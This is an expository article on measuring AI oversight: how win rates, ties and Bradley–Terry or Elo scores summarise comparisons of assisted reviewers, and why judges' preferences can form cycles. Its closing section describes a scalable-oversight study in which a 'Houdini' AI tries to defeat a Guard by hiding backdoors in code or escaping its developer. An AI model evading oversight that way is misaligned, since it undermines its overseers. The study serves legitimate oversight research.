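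With right-or-wrong verdicts and a perfect rater, Hand's paradox disappears if ties count as half. The win rate then depends only on the two accuracies, which are the same whether one compares verdicts on the same program or on random ones. The decisive win rate, which leaves out ties, can still differ between the two methods. For random pairs it follows the odds formula exactly, even if programs differ in difficulty, because the programs are drawn independently and so the errors are independent too. The aid that corrected 10 verdicts and spoiled none would win 100% of decisive comparisons on the same answers, but far fewer on random ones.

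### Narrow wins and large losses

In Hand's example, the assisted reviewer wins 67% of comparisons on the same program, but the average score falls from 3 to 2 because two scores rise by one point and the third falls by five. A win rate doesn't measure the size of each gain or loss, so it can favor an overseer who is usually slightly better and occasionally much worse.

Suppose two reviewers check 100 programs. Both reach the right verdict on 60 of them, but the assisted reviewer's critique is slightly better written each time. On the other 40, the assisted reviewer misses a severe security bug that the unassisted reviewer catches. A rater who compares critiques would give the assisted reviewer a 60% win rate, although that reviewer's accuracy is 40 points lower. The perfect rater would call the first 60 comparisons ties, which gives a win rate of 30% if each tie counts as half a win. Plain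 accuracy has a similar weakness, because it counts a missed typo and a missed security hole as one error each.

Researchers sometimes record how much better one output is rated than another and then leave this out of the win rate, as in the CriticGPT study. *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* counts both "somewhat better" and "much better" ratings as wins.

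Two raters can produce nearly the same win rate and still disagree widely about the size of a gain. *A Memorization Floor for LLM Refinement of Decompiled Code* (2026) provides an example. The study used language models to improve code that a program had reconstructed from compiled software. A human rater and an AI judge both preferred the improved version in 18 to 20 of 20 pairs, but the AI judge's scores implied an improvement 2.8 times as large as the human's did. The study had only one human rater and no independent check on either rater, so we can't tell whose estimate was more accurate.

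One remedy is to ask raters how much each improvement is worth. Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, asked five people what they would pay to replace one AI response with another, and collected more than 25,000 such judgments. The stated value of replacing an error message with a full answer to a question about data structures was 6.34. The stated value of replacing a correct explanation of the phrase "nuclear family" with a more formal and informative one was 0.13, though a win rate would count each improvement as one win.

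There is some evidence that the prices contained real information, though people might find prices hard to state consistently. Whitfill and Slocum trained one model on the prices and another on choices alone, then compared the preferences each model implied with prices they had held back. The model trained on prices had a 56% smaller squared error. It had an advantage because it had learned from the same kind of data, but that advantage should have been small if choices already captured how much people cared. Raters reported that stating a price took only about 6 to 10% longer than choosing. However, they were not spending their own money, and a rater who doesn't notice a security bug won't put a high price on fixing it.

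### Does only the win rate matter?

Despite these limitations, Zhang and Ranganath subtitled their paper "Everything should be understood through win rate". To support this claim, they start from two conditions and prove that only a form of win rate respects both preferences and their prevalence.

One condition, preference-consistency, covers the simplest case, in which there is one query and each side has one fixed output. The score must then rise whenever the probability that raters prefer the competitor's output rises. The other condition, prevalence-consistency, requires the score to weight cases by how often they occur. If 70% of queries are about Python and 30% are about Java, the overall score must be 0.7 times the Python score plus 0.3 times the Java score. The same rule applies to mixtures of the competitor's outputs and to mixtures of the comparator's.

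In the proof, any collection of queries and outputs is a mixture of single cases, so prevalence-consistency makes the overall score a weighted average of the scores for those cases. Preference-consistency makes each case's score an increasing function *h* of its preference probability. The overall score is therefore the weighted average of *h*(preference probability), which is the ordinary win rate if *h* leaves the probability unchanged.

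Both conditions are reasonable, and they exclude some scores that people use. If a tie counts as a preference probability of 50%, the half-tie win rate satisfies them but the decisive win rate doesn't. The two aids tried on 1,000 answers each had decisive win rates of 100% and 60.4%, which average 80.2%, but combining the two sets gives 210 wins and 131 losses, a decisive win rate of 61.6%. Their half-tie win rates, 50.5% and 53.5%, average to the combined rate of 52.0%.

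But the proof leaves the choice of *h* open, and that choice can determine which overseer scores higher. Suppose raters have a 60% chance of preferring one overseer's critiques to the comparator's on each item. For another overseer, the chance is 99% on a fifth of the items and 49% on the rest. The first overseer has the higher ordinary win rate, 60% against 59%. If *h* is instead the logarithm of the odds, which Zhang and Ranganath connect to standard RLHF, the second overseer scores more than twice as high, 0.89 against 0.41. The proof also takes the queries, the comparator and the raters as given.

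No choice of *h* can recover how much better one output is than the other. Suppose that in one case every rater prefers a critique that catches a security hole to one that misses it, and in another every rater prefers a critique without a spelling mistake to one with a mistake. The preference probability is 100% in both cases, so *h* must give both the same score. This follows from the proof's requirement that the score for a single case depend only on how likely raters are to prefer one output, and is not a finding about good evaluation. The same requirement also excludes ground truth from the score.

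Whitfill and Slocum prove that no method given only wins and losses can always find the model its developer would most prefer, because developers with different priorities can see the same wins and losses. In their example, one model wins two of three prompts through better style, and the developer values each win at 0.2. The other model wins the third by correcting a dangerous medical error, which the developer values at 100, so the developer should choose that model. A developer who valued all three improvements equally would see the same results but should choose the first model.

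The two proofs are compatible, because Zhang and Ranganath limit their claim to conclusions drawn from "preference data alone". An oversight researcher could partly make up for the missing margins by including more programs with severe bugs, since the evaluator in the proof can choose the queries. But someone would first have to decide which bugs are severe and how much more they should count, and a record of wins and losses doesn't contain that information.

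## How ties change the number

A record of wins and losses can also leave out the comparisons that nobody won. Suppose raters compare 100 pairs of critiques, and the assisted reviewer wins 30, loses 20 and ties 50. A study could truthfully report this result in any of these ways:

| Rule for ties | Calculation | Reported result |
|---|---|---|
| Drop them (decisive win rate) | 30/50 | 60% |
| Count each as half a win (half-tie win rate) | (30 + 25)/100 | 55% |
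| Count them as wins for neither side | 30/100 | 30% |
| Count them as successes ("wins or ties") | (30 + 50)/100 | 80% |
| Subtract losses from wins | (30 − 20)/100 | net gain of 10 points |
| Report everything separately | none | 30 wins, 20 losses, 50 ties |

A study can also make raters pick a winner in every pair. The win rate then depends on how they split the 50 pairs they would have called ties, and could be anywhere from 30% to 80%.

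Chatbot Arena, a public website where people vote between answers from two anonymous AI models, counts a tie as half a win for each side. Huang, Sun and Yang (2026), in *Prompt Perturbation for Reliable LLM Evaluation over Comparison Graphs*, call this common rule a heuristic. *Ground, Iterate, Trace* (2026), which compares AI research agents, counts a tie as a win for neither side but includes it in the total number of comparisons. Only 4 of 168 pairs tied on one of its benchmarks, so the rule made little difference there. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.2* reports a "wins or ties" rate of 70.9% on GDPval, which compares the model's work with that of industry professionals. We can infer that the model lost 29.1% of comparisons, but not how many it won. If more than 41.8% were ties, it lost more often than it won.

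When ties are common, the win rate depends heavily on how they are counted. Physicians in *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* compared the accuracy of answers from OpenEvidence, an AI tool for clinicians, and GPT-5.5. They preferred OpenEvidence in 45.0% of comparisons and GPT-5.5 in 14.7%, and the remaining 40.3% were ties. The study reports the first figure as OpenEvidence's win rate, which readers could mistake for a loss if they assume that 50% is the break-even point. Counting each tie as half a win would give about 65%, and excluding ties would give about 75%.

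The rule can even change which of two aids looks better. For example, the aid that corrected 10 verdicts and spoiled none has a higher decisive win rate than the one that corrected 200 and spoiled 131, but a lower half-tie win rate. Readers need the counts to check for such reversals. *ORAV* (2026), a benchmark for AI-generated video with sound, prints the wins, losses and ties under each win rate.

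### What a tie can mean

Raters could have called those 50 comparisons ties for several reasons. Both critiques may describe the same real bug, or both may miss it. One may explain the bug better, but not by enough for the rater to notice. Or the critiques may disagree about how a Python library behaves, and the rater may not know the library well enough to tell which is right. In that last case, one critique could be much better than the other.

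If A is slightly better than B and B is slightly better than C, raters who overlook small differences may notice only the combined difference between A and C. A would then tie with B, and B with C, but A and C would not tie. Huang and colleagues treat this pattern as an inconsistency, even though overlooked small differences can explain it.

Raters also disagree about how small a difference must be to count as a tie. *Transitivity, Time Consumption, and Quality of Preference Judgments in Crowdsourcing* (2021) let crowdworkers choose A, B or a tie. Their agreement on whether a comparison was a tie was only 0.073, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. When the researchers grouped ties with either A or B, agreement was about 0.25. A different group of raters could therefore produce a different number of ties from the same critiques.

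Some ties come from the analysis. *ORAV* shows its AI judge each pair in both orders and records a tie if the preference changes with the order. This is a sensible precaution, but it counts an inconsistent preference the same way as a judgment that the two outputs are equally good.

Comparing verdicts probably produces many more ties than comparing critiques, because two verdicts on the same item are often identical. In *Confidence and Stability of Global and Pairwise Scores in NLP Evaluation*, Levtsov and Ustalov (2025) compared nine programs that detect toxic comments. When they reduced each program's output to yes or no, 88% of comparisons were ties.

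### When both overseers are wrong

Suppose a perfect rater, who prefers whichever overseer has the right verdict, produced the 30 wins, 20 losses and 50 ties. If both overseers were right on all 50 tied items, the assisted overseer's accuracy was 80% and the other's was 70%. If both were wrong on all 50, the accuracies were 30% and 20%. Assistance added 10 percentage points either way, but in the second case the assisted overseer still got most verdicts wrong.

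Every row of the table above is the same in both cases. Reporting wins, losses and ties separately isn't enough to distinguish them unless the study also separates ties in which both were right from ties in which both were wrong.

Ties in which both are wrong matter most for oversight because the aid did nothing to prevent these errors. With or without help, reviewers approve a faulty program or reject a sound one. Anyone deciding whether to rely on assisted reviewers needs to know how often this happens, and the aid's developers would want to look at those programs first.

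Researchers sometimes know whether both models in a tie succeeded or both failed, but count the two kinds of tie together. In *Ranking Reasoning LLMs under Test-Time Scaling*, Hariri, Hinczewski and colleagues (2026) recorded whether 20 AI models solved each of a set of math problems. In their pairwise counts, a tie means both models solved the problem or both failed. Combining these ties does little harm to their ranking of the models, but the counts alone can't show whether the best model solves most of the problems or very few.

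Chatbot Arena gives voters a separate button for "both are bad". *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) analyzed about 1.8 million votes from 2023 and 2024, of which 18.7% were ties and 17.0% were "both are bad". Among pairs of models that had not changed during that time, the share of "both are bad" votes on the same pair rose by 1.91 percentage points a month in 2024, while the stronger model's share of decisive votes showed no trend. A decisive win rate would not have shown the change. A half-tie win rate that counted "both are bad" as a tie would have moved toward 50%, making the stronger model appear to lose some of its lead.

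But "both are bad" is still a rater's opinion. Chen and colleagues tested whether harder prompts, changes to the website or changes in how companies ran the models could explain the rise, and concluded that the voters had become harder to please. In an oversight study that relied on such a button, stricter raters could likewise make the overseers seem worse than they are.

Other projects offer the option more narrowly or later discard the votes cast for it. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), a collection of human preferences for training AI, lets raters answer that neither response is valid, but only for egregious problems. Lee (2026), in *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?*, analyzed votes on AI-written code and dropped those for "Tie" and "Both Bad". Dropping them suited Lee's question of how many votes it takes to detect a preference.

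A rater can report that both overseers are wrong only if the rater knows the right answer. If both overseers miss a subtle bug, the rater will often miss it too, and may then call a tie because both critiques seem fine, or prefer the better-written one. CriticGPT's raters had a description of the known bug, so they could have noticed when both critiques missed it. Without such a description, a study needs another source of ground truth to count these cases.

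### Two models of ties

The Bradley–Terry model gives each competitor a positive strength. If the assisted overseer has strength *λ*₁ and the unassisted one *λ*₀, the assisted overseer wins with probability *λ*₁/(*λ*₁ + *λ*₀). The model doesn't allow for ties, so statisticians have extended it in two main ways. *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2024) compares them.

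Rao and Kupper's 1967 model adds a number *ν*, which is at least 1:

P(assisted wins) = *λ*₁/(*λ*₁ + *νλ*₀)

P(unassisted wins) = *λ*₀/(*λ*₀ + *νλ*₁)

P(tie) = (*ν*² − 1)*λ*₁*λ*₀ / [(*λ*₁ + *νλ*₀)(*λ*₀ + *νλ*₁)]

Here the rater has a noisy impression of the gap between the two items and calls a tie if the perceived gap is below a threshold, the logarithm of *ν*. If *ν* is 1, the threshold is zero and there are no ties.

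Davidson's 1970 model instead adds a number *δ*, which is at least 0:

P(assisted wins) = *λ*₁/(*λ*₁ + *λ*₀ + *δ*√(*λ*₁*λ*₀))

P(unassisted wins) = *λ*₀/(*λ*₁ + *λ*₀ + *δ*√(*λ*₁*λ*₀))

P(tie) = *δ*√(*λ*₁*λ*₀)/(*λ*₁ + *λ*₀ + *δ*√(*λ*₁*λ*₀))

Davidson started from two requirements instead of a threshold. The odds of winning rather than losing must stay at *λ*₁/*λ*₀ however many ties there are, and the chance of a tie must be proportional to the geometric mean of the two sides' chances of winning. A tie is then a third possible outcome, most likely when the competitors are evenly matched.

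Both models can fit the 30 wins, 20 losses and 50 ties exactly, but they give different estimates of the overseers' relative strength. In Davidson's model, the assisted overseer is 1.5 times as strong and would win 60% of the time if there were no ties. In Rao and Kupper's model, it is 1.31 times as strong and would win 56.7% of the time without ties.

The results differ because each method implies a different split of the 50 ties. Davidson's model, like the rule of dropping ties, implies that they would have split 30 to 20, in the same proportion as the other comparisons. Rao and Kupper's model assumes that the rater's impression was close to even in those cases, so they would have split 26.7 to 23.3. The half-tie rule splits them 25 to 25, which is the best choice if a tie means that the two verdicts were equally right or equally wrong.

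The treatment of ties affects the size of the gaps between competitors more than their order. According to *Ranking in the generalized Bradley-Terry models when the strong connection condition fails* (2014), when every pair meets equally often, Davidson's model gives the same ranking as awarding two points for a win and one for a tie. The order of systems in *ORAV* was the same under both models and under the half-tie rule.

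How ties are handled can change the size of an estimated effect. *Similar Models, Broken Odds* (Bakshi, Bose and colleagues, 2026) estimates how much more one-sided Chatbot Arena votes between two versions of the same model are than Bradley–Terry scores imply. The estimate was 1.37 times with ties dropped, 1.21 with Davidson's model and 1.19 with ties counted as half wins.

Both models treat ties the same way whether both overseers are right or both are wrong. With a single value of *ν* or *δ*, they also imply that evenly matched competitors tie most often, which needn't be true of verdicts. If errors are independent, two overseers who are each right half the time will tie on 50% of items, whereas one with 99% accuracy and one with 60% will tie on 59.8%. *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots* (2024) found that one tie parameter was too few for chatbot votes as well, and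 let it vary between pairs.

Similarity seems to be one reason that some pairs tie more often than others. Bakshi and colleagues found that 44% of votes between versions of the same model were ties, compared with 35% for unrelated models, and closeness in strength did not fully explain the gap. An assisted and an unassisted reviewer from the same pool may also tie more often than two unrelated overseers.

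### Whether a draw means equal ability

*Drawing Conclusions from Draws* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a draw between two AI models indicates equal ability. It used three sets of votes from Chatbot Arena, covering text chat, web search and questions about images. In each set, 30% to 40% of the votes were draws.

In their first experiment, Tang and colleagues predicted the outcome of each vote in order, including draws, from the models' current ratings. Rating systems normally move two models' ratings closer together after a draw. When the researchers skipped those updates, predictions improved by a relative 1 to 3%, though the system that gained least improved by only 0.5% on average. Skipping the same number of updates at random did not help, so the gain did not come from using less data. The absolute gain was small. With Elo ratings, for example, accuracy on the web-search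 votes rose from 43.9% to 45.0%.

Tang and colleagues then had GPT-4.1 label 3,000 queries for difficulty and subjectivity. Draws were 1.37 times as likely for the easiest queries and 1.35 times as likely for the most objective ones. If 35% of other queries ended in a draw, about 48% of the easiest ones would. The gap between two models' ratings hardly mattered, though models with very different ratings drew slightly less often. Tang and colleagues suggest that any model can answer a very easy query and that objective queries lead models to the same answer.

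Lee, by contrast, found that among pairs of Arena models with at least 200 decisive votes, ties were much more common when those votes were nearly even. The median tie rate was 11.4% overall and 21.1% for close pairs. The two studies may disagree because they counted different votes as ties. Tang and colleagues' rate of 30 to 40% is similar to the combined rate of ties and "both are bad" votes that Chen, Zheng and Zhu found, whereas Lee's tie rate was much lower. Lee also measured closeness from votes between the two models, not from their overall ratings.

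Applying either finding directly to critiques would be risky. An obvious bug may well produce a tie because both reviewers find it, just as an easy query does. But two reviewers who find the same bug can still write very different critiques, and a rater may then pick a winner. Tang and colleagues did not separate "both bad" from other draws or check whether the answers were correct, so we can't tell from their results how many draws were shared failures.

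A study of oversight should keep ties even if dropping them improves prediction. Tang and colleagues wanted ratings that predict future votes, but researchers measuring how much an aid improves accuracy need the ties, because the same decisive win rate can reflect a large gain or a tiny one, depending on how many comparisons are tied.

### Making raters choose

When raters are forced to choose a winner, no ties are recorded, but the situations that cause them still occur. If raters pick at random in the 50 tied comparisons, the win rate will average 55%, as under the half-tie rule, but chance alone could easily move it a few points either way. If they tend to pick the longer critique, and the assisted reviewer usually writes it, those comparisons might split 40 to 10 in its favor, making the win rate 70%.

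The argument for forced choice is that people may call a tie when they have a weak but real preference. *A practical guide and software for analysing pairwise comparison experiments* (2017) simulated raters who say "no preference" whenever a difference is below some threshold. Splitting these "no preference" votes evenly between the two options gave more precise estimates but underestimated the differences.

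There is also evidence that AI judges can detect differences between responses they score equally. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026), an AI judge that scored responses one at a time gave 59.8% of pairs equal scores. When it compared the same pairs directly, only 3.9% were ties, and the study's measure of how well it chose between two responses rose from 60.5% to 80.6%. Random guesses on the extra choices should not have produced that improvement.

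*The Coin Flip Judge?* (Yagubyan, 2026) shows, however, that some of these choices are unstable. For each of 29 tasks, two older OpenAI models, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini, compared two good answers 50 times and also scored each answer 50 times. On a 10-point scale, the average scores for the two answers differed by only 0.19 points for one judge and 0.36 for the other. The judges still usually picked a winner, but on average 13.6% of comparisons gave a different verdict from that judge's most common one for the task. For 28% of the tasks, more than a fifth of comparisons gave a different verdict.

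Yagubyan calls these forced choices, but the prompts allowed the judges to answer "tie". In the least stable case, "tie" was the most common verdict but came up in only 44% of runs. So even with a tie option, the judges declared winners that they did not choose consistently across runs.

The nearly equal scores do not prove that the answers were equally good. Some tasks received the same verdict in all 50 runs. The judge may have detected a real difference that a 10-point scale was too coarse to record, or it may have had a consistent bias. Making the judges' output as deterministic as possible reduced the share of changed verdicts to 2.8% for GPT-4o-mini and 7.9% for GPT-4.1-mini, but this does not show that the verdicts were correct.

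Yagubyan chose pairs for their similar quality, so verdicts would probably change less often when one answer is clearly better. But an aid that makes only a small difference will produce many close pairs, and a single forced choice would record each of them as a win or a loss.

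## The Bradley–Terry model and intransitive preferences

Each win rate discussed so far compares two overseers. A study may test more, such as reviewers working alone, reviewers with one aid, reviewers with a different aid, and an AI with no human help. These four overseers make six pairs, and the study may have compared only some of them. Researchers often summarize such results with Bradley–Terry strength scores, and they can also use the scores to predict the result for a pair that nobody compared. Both uses rely on assumptions that raters' preferences can violate, most clearly by forming a cycle.

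### The formula and how researchers fit it

Under the Bradley–Terry model, as before, an overseer with strength *λ*₁ beats one with strength *λ*₂ with probability *λ*₁/(*λ*₁ + *λ*₂), so a strength of 3 beats a strength of 2 in 60% of comparisons. Strengths of 30 and 20 would give the same result, because only the ratio matters. Researchers often use the logarithm of the strength, *θ* = ln *λ*, so that the probability depends on a difference:

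P(1 beats 2) = 1/(1 + e^(*θ*₂ − *θ*₁))

This is the logistic function. The Elo scale, which comes from chess, is the same model in other units. With *R* = 400 log₁₀ *λ*,

P(1 beats 2) = 1/(1 + 10^((*R*₂ − *R*₁)/400))

A 400-point gap means odds of ten to one, or a win rate of 90.9%. A win rate of 60.4% corresponds to a gap of 400 × log₁₀(0.604/0.396), or about 73 points.

When only two overseers are compared, the 73-point difference contains the same information as the 60.4% win rate, so a study that compares one aid with one baseline does not need the Bradley–Terry model.

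To fit the model, researchers look for the scores that make the observed results most probable. If *W*ᵢⱼ is the number of times overseer *i* beat overseer *j*, they maximize

Σ *W*ᵢⱼ ln P(*i* beats *j*)

over all pairs. They fix one score, usually at zero, because adding the same number to every score changes no prediction. Huang and colleagues count each tie as half a win for both sides before fitting, and the Rao–Kupper and Davidson models are alternatives that include ties directly. At the best fit, each overseer's predicted total of wins equals its actual total. The predicted win rate for a particular pair can still be wrong.

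### Predicting a comparison

The CriticGPT study provides an example. Against unassisted contractors, CriticGPT alone had a win rate of 62.8% and contractors with CriticGPT had one of 60.4%. None of the three win rates in the study's appendix compares CriticGPT with the human-machine team. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the odds for that pair are the ratio of the two known odds:

(0.628/0.372) ÷ (0.604/0.396) = 1.688 ÷ 1.525 = 1.107

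Odds of 1.107 to 1 correspond to a 52.5% win rate for CriticGPT against the team. On the Elo scale, CriticGPT is 91 points above the unassisted contractors and the team is 73 points above them, so CriticGPT leads the team by 18 points.

Sampling error alone makes this prediction imprecise. If the errors in the two win rates are independent, its 69% interval (the level the study uses) runs from about 49% to 56%. A larger sample would narrow the interval but would not test the Bradley–Terry model. Raters may have preferred CriticGPT and the team to unassisted contractors because both were more comprehensive. CriticGPT and the team were about equally comprehensive, so raters comparing those two may have paid more attention to false alarms, and the team had fewer.

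Suppose CriticGPT had a win rate of only 45% in a direct test against the team. If each of the three pairs had the same number of comparisons, refitting the model would rank the team first. It would predict win rates against unassisted contractors of 62.8% for the team and 60.4% for CriticGPT, the reverse of the observed figures. The 52.5% is therefore a prediction that needs its own test, and an unremarkable result could reverse the ranking.

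### What the model assumes

The Bradley–Terry model gives each overseer a single strength, whoever the opponent is. That assumption fails if an overseer does especially well against some opponents, as the team might against CriticGPT. On Chatbot Arena, one score per model doesn't fit every pair. Bakshi and colleagues found that votes between versions of the same model are more one-sided than the scores imply.

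The Bradley–Terry model also assumes that the logistic function correctly turns differences in strength into probabilities. The choice of function hardly matters for small gaps. The normal curve, used earlier to convert to Cohen's *d*, also predicts 52.5% for CriticGPT against the team. The choice can matter more for large gaps. If A beats B 90% of the time and B beats C 90% of the time, the logistic function predicts that C will beat A in 1.2% of comparisons, and the normal curve predicts 0.5%.

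With a perfect rater, the correct function depends on the rule for ties. If ties count as half, the win rate rises linearly with the difference in accuracy. Overseers with accuracies of 90%, 70% and 50% would produce win rates of 60% for each neighboring pair and 70% for the first against the last, whereas the Bradley–Terry model would predict 69.2% from the two 60% rates. If the study drops ties, the earlier odds formula is the Bradley–Terry model, with each overseer's odds of being right as its strength, so the model is exact whenever that formula's assumptions hold.

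The usual Bradley–Terry fit treats comparisons as independent. In the CriticGPT study, a rater who scored four critiques side by side produced six comparisons from four scores. If the first critique scored higher than the second and the second higher than the third, the first had to beat the third. Treating the six comparisons as independent makes the fitted scores seem more certain than they are. This design also rules out cycles among one rater's comparisons for one program, so their absence there is not evidence for the model.

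Finally, the win probability for a pair must not depend on the item or the rater. A pooled score averages over both, and this can break the model even if it holds perfectly within each category of task. Raman, Fang and Chen (2026), in *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards*, point out the reason: an average of logistic functions is generally not itself a logistic function. Suppose half the programs are in Python and half in Java, and three overseers have these win rates:

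| Comparison | Python | Java | Pooled |
|---|---|---|---|
| A against B | 90% | 50% | 70% |
| B against C | 50% | 90% | 70% |
| A against C | 90% | 90% | 90% |

The model fits the win rates in each language exactly. In Python, B and C are equally strong and A is nine times as strong as either. But given the first two pooled rates, the model predicts that A will beat C 84.5% of the time, and the actual rate is 90%.

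With three categories, pooling can even create a cycle. Suppose the strengths of A, B and C are 100, 10 and 1 in the first category, 1, 100 and 10 in the second, and 10, 1 and 100 in the third. A beats B 91% of the time in two categories and 1% of the time in the other, for an average of 61%. By the same arithmetic, B beats C and C beats A, each 61% of the time.

Real competitors do have lasting strengths in particular categories, though perhaps not such extreme ones. Raman and colleagues compared developers' best models on LM Arena, as Chatbot Arena was later known, from March 2024 to September 2026. After they removed each developer's overall strength and each category's average, most of the remaining differences fluctuated around zero. But in 29 of 104 developer-category pairs, the difference kept the same sign in every quarter. Cohere's models, for example, were consistently better at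 creative writing than expected from their overall strength.

### Weak and strong transitivity

Preferences are transitive if preferring A to B and B to C means preferring A to C. Because a win rate is a probability, researchers use two versions of this condition. Both apply when A beats B at least half the time and B beats C at least half the time.

- Weak stochastic transitivity requires A to beat C at least half the time.
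- Strong stochastic transitivity requires A to beat C at least as often as A beats B, and at least as often as B beats C.

The Bradley–Terry model implies both and also fixes A's exact win rate against C, because the odds of A beating C must equal the odds of A beating B times the odds of B beating C.

Preferences can satisfy weak transitivity but not strong transitivity. In the hypothetical test above, the team beat CriticGPT 55% of the time, CriticGPT beat unassisted contractors 62.8% of the time, and the team beat unassisted contractors 60.4% of the time. These results satisfy weak transitivity because the team beat both opponents more than half the time. Strong transitivity would require the team to beat unassisted contractors at least 62.8% of the time, and the Bradley–Terry model would require 67.4%. A ranking of the three would still make sense, but the gaps between their scores would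 be unreliable.

If weak transitivity fails, no ranking can match the preferences. This can happen even when every rater is consistent. Suppose three equal groups of raters compare critiques written by three overseers. The first group cares only about thoroughness, the second only about avoiding false alarms, and the third only about brevity.

| Overseer | Thoroughness | Fewest false alarms | Brevity |
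|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1st | 3rd | 2nd |
| B | 2nd | 1st | 3rd |
| C | 3rd | 2nd | 1st |

Raters who value thoroughness or brevity prefer A to B, those who value thoroughness or want few false alarms prefer B to C, and those who want few false alarms or value brevity prefer C to A. A therefore beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, each in 67% of comparisons, a cycle known as the Condorcet paradox.

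If each pair is compared equally often, every overseer wins half of its comparisons, so the best-fitting Bradley–Terry scores are equal. The model then predicts a 50% win rate for every pair, although one overseer in each pair actually wins 67% of the time. Collecting more votes would not close this 17-point gap. Equal scores here don't mean that raters found the critiques equally good, nor are they evidence that the overseers are equally accurate.

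A study that used only one baseline would miss the cycle and report a clear winner. With A as the baseline, C has a win rate of 67% and B has a win rate of 33%, so C ranks first. A ranks first if the baseline is B, and B ranks first if the baseline is C.

A perfect rater can't produce such a cycle when all the overseers check the same items. That rater prefers one overseer to another in most comparisons only if the first is more accurate, and accuracies can always be ranked. So if a cycle is too large to be due to chance, the raters were not simply identifying the correct verdicts.

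### How often AI judges' preferences form cycles

A single rater can also have cyclic preferences. Xu, Ruis and colleagues tested this in *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) using AlpacaEval, a benchmark in which an AI judge compares two models' responses to the same instruction. They chose four sets of three models, some close in quality and some far apart, and checked whether the judge's three preferences on each instruction were transitive. They showed the judge each pair in both orders and averaged the results to reduce the effect of presentation order.

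With GPT-4 Turbo as the judge, preferences were intransitive on 4 to 8% of instructions. The rate was highest when all three models were similar in quality, as is likely when an aid makes a small difference. With the weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo, the rate was 21 to 23% in every set of models. Deciding each comparison by a coin flip would give a rate of 25%, because two of the eight possible outcomes are cycles. The weaker judge was therefore not much more consistent than chance. Presentation order affected at least one of its three preferences on more than 96% of instructions.

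Order did not explain every cycle, since some remained on instructions where GPT-4 Turbo gave the same preferences in both orders. Asking the judge to reason step by step reduced the effect of order but produced more intransitive preferences. Letting it declare ties also made intransitive preferences more common. A checklist of criteria helped slightly.

These inconsistencies mostly averaged out. Xu and colleagues compared the overall win rates of 20 models, with GPT-4 Turbo judging each pair in both orders, and found no cycles. When they showed it each pair only once, in a random order, a few cycles appeared.

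The win rates still didn't fit the Bradley–Terry model exactly. GPT-4 Turbo, which was also one of the competitors, had a 50% win rate against GPT-4o, and GPT-4o had a 68% win rate against Claude 3 Opus. Under Bradley–Terry, GPT-4 Turbo should therefore have beaten Claude 3 Opus 68% of the time, but the actual rate was 72%. The difference is 33 Elo points, almost half the gap that a 60.4% win rate represents.

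These differences were enough to change rankings. Xu and colleagues used each of the 20 models in turn as the baseline and ranked the models by their win rates against it. Only 20% of the models had the same rank in all 20 lists, and any two lists agreed on the exact rank of 61% of models on average. This is a strict test, because when two nearly equal models swap places, both count as changes. Comparing every model with every other and fitting Bradley–Terry scores produced a ranking somewhat closer to Chatbot Arena's. With an adjustment for response length, the rank correlation (where 1 is perfect agreement) rose from 0.950 to 0.964.

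Both judges are now old. The GPT-4 Turbo version dates from November 2023, when GPT-3.5 Turbo was already the weaker model. *Aspect-wise Pairwise Tournaments for Test-Time Selection* (Guan and Du, 2026) measured transitivity with two 2025 models, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5 mini. The judges compared AI-written solutions to problems in mathematics, chess and other subjects, and each comparison covered one aspect, such as logical soundness or edge cases. Preferences were transitive in 89 to 98% of sets of three solutions, depending on the judge and the aspect.

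The remaining 2 to 11% is similar to GPT-4 Turbo's rate in the earlier study, but the tasks differ too much to show whether judges have improved. Guan and Du asked about one aspect at a time, which should make consistency easier, and many of their problems had a definite answer. Consistent preferences could also be wrong. When only one of the two solutions was correct, the majority vote across aspects chose the wrong one in about 8 to 22% of cases, depending on the subject and the models.

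Huang and colleagues tested GPT-5 and an open judge model on 80 questions, each in five wordings, with answers from 20 AI models. With both judges, the wordings that produced more cycles also tended to produce rankings further from Chatbot Arena's. Cycles may therefore be a useful warning sign, though they could also occur because the answers to some questions are hard to tell apart.

### A theorem about cycles

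*Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (Liu, Long and colleagues, 2025) proves that, if no pair of responses is evenly split, scores can rank the majority's choice higher in every pair if and only if the majority's preferences contain no cycle. This applies to any method that gives each response a single score, because the theorem requires only the correct order within each pair. The Bradley–Terry model must also match the size of every majority, so it can fail even when there are no cycles. The paper also proves that any longer cycle contains a cycle of three, so checking every set of three responses is enough to rule out cycles.

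They then prove that cycles become almost certain as the number of responses grows. With at least three raters and *n* responses, the probability of at least one cycle is at least 1 − *c*₁e^(−*c*₂*n*), where *c*₁ and *c*₂ are positive constants. They conclude from this that RLHF, which trains on a single reward score, can't fully represent human preferences.

This second result depends on how the raters form their preferences. In the simplest version, each rater independently draws a ranking at random, with every ranking equally likely. Real raters share many preferences. For example, most would rank a critique that finds a serious bug above one that finds nothing. Liu and colleagues also prove a version in which some responses are more likely to rank highly. But that version limits how much more popular one response can be than another, and the limit stays the same however many responses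 there are, so a large set will contain many close competitors.

The result also concerns large sets of responses, whereas an oversight study may compare only three or four overseers. If three raters rank three overseers at random, only 12 of the 216 combinations (5.6%) produce a cycle. With many responses, a single cycle anywhere satisfies the theorem, even if nearly every set of three is transitive. The theorem is therefore a good reason to check for cycles, but it doesn't show how common they are in practice.

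### Putting overseers on an Elo scale

*Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) uses Elo scores to estimate how well weaker AI systems can oversee stronger ones. The scores come from games between a Guard, the overseer, and a Houdini, an AI that tries to defeat oversight. In one game, the Houdini hides a backdoor in a program and the Guard inspects the code. The others are debate, the party game Mafia, and a simulated attempt by an AI to escape from its developer. Because the competitors are an overseer and its opponent, a win rate measures how often oversight succeeds under the game's rules, rather than which critique a rater prefers.

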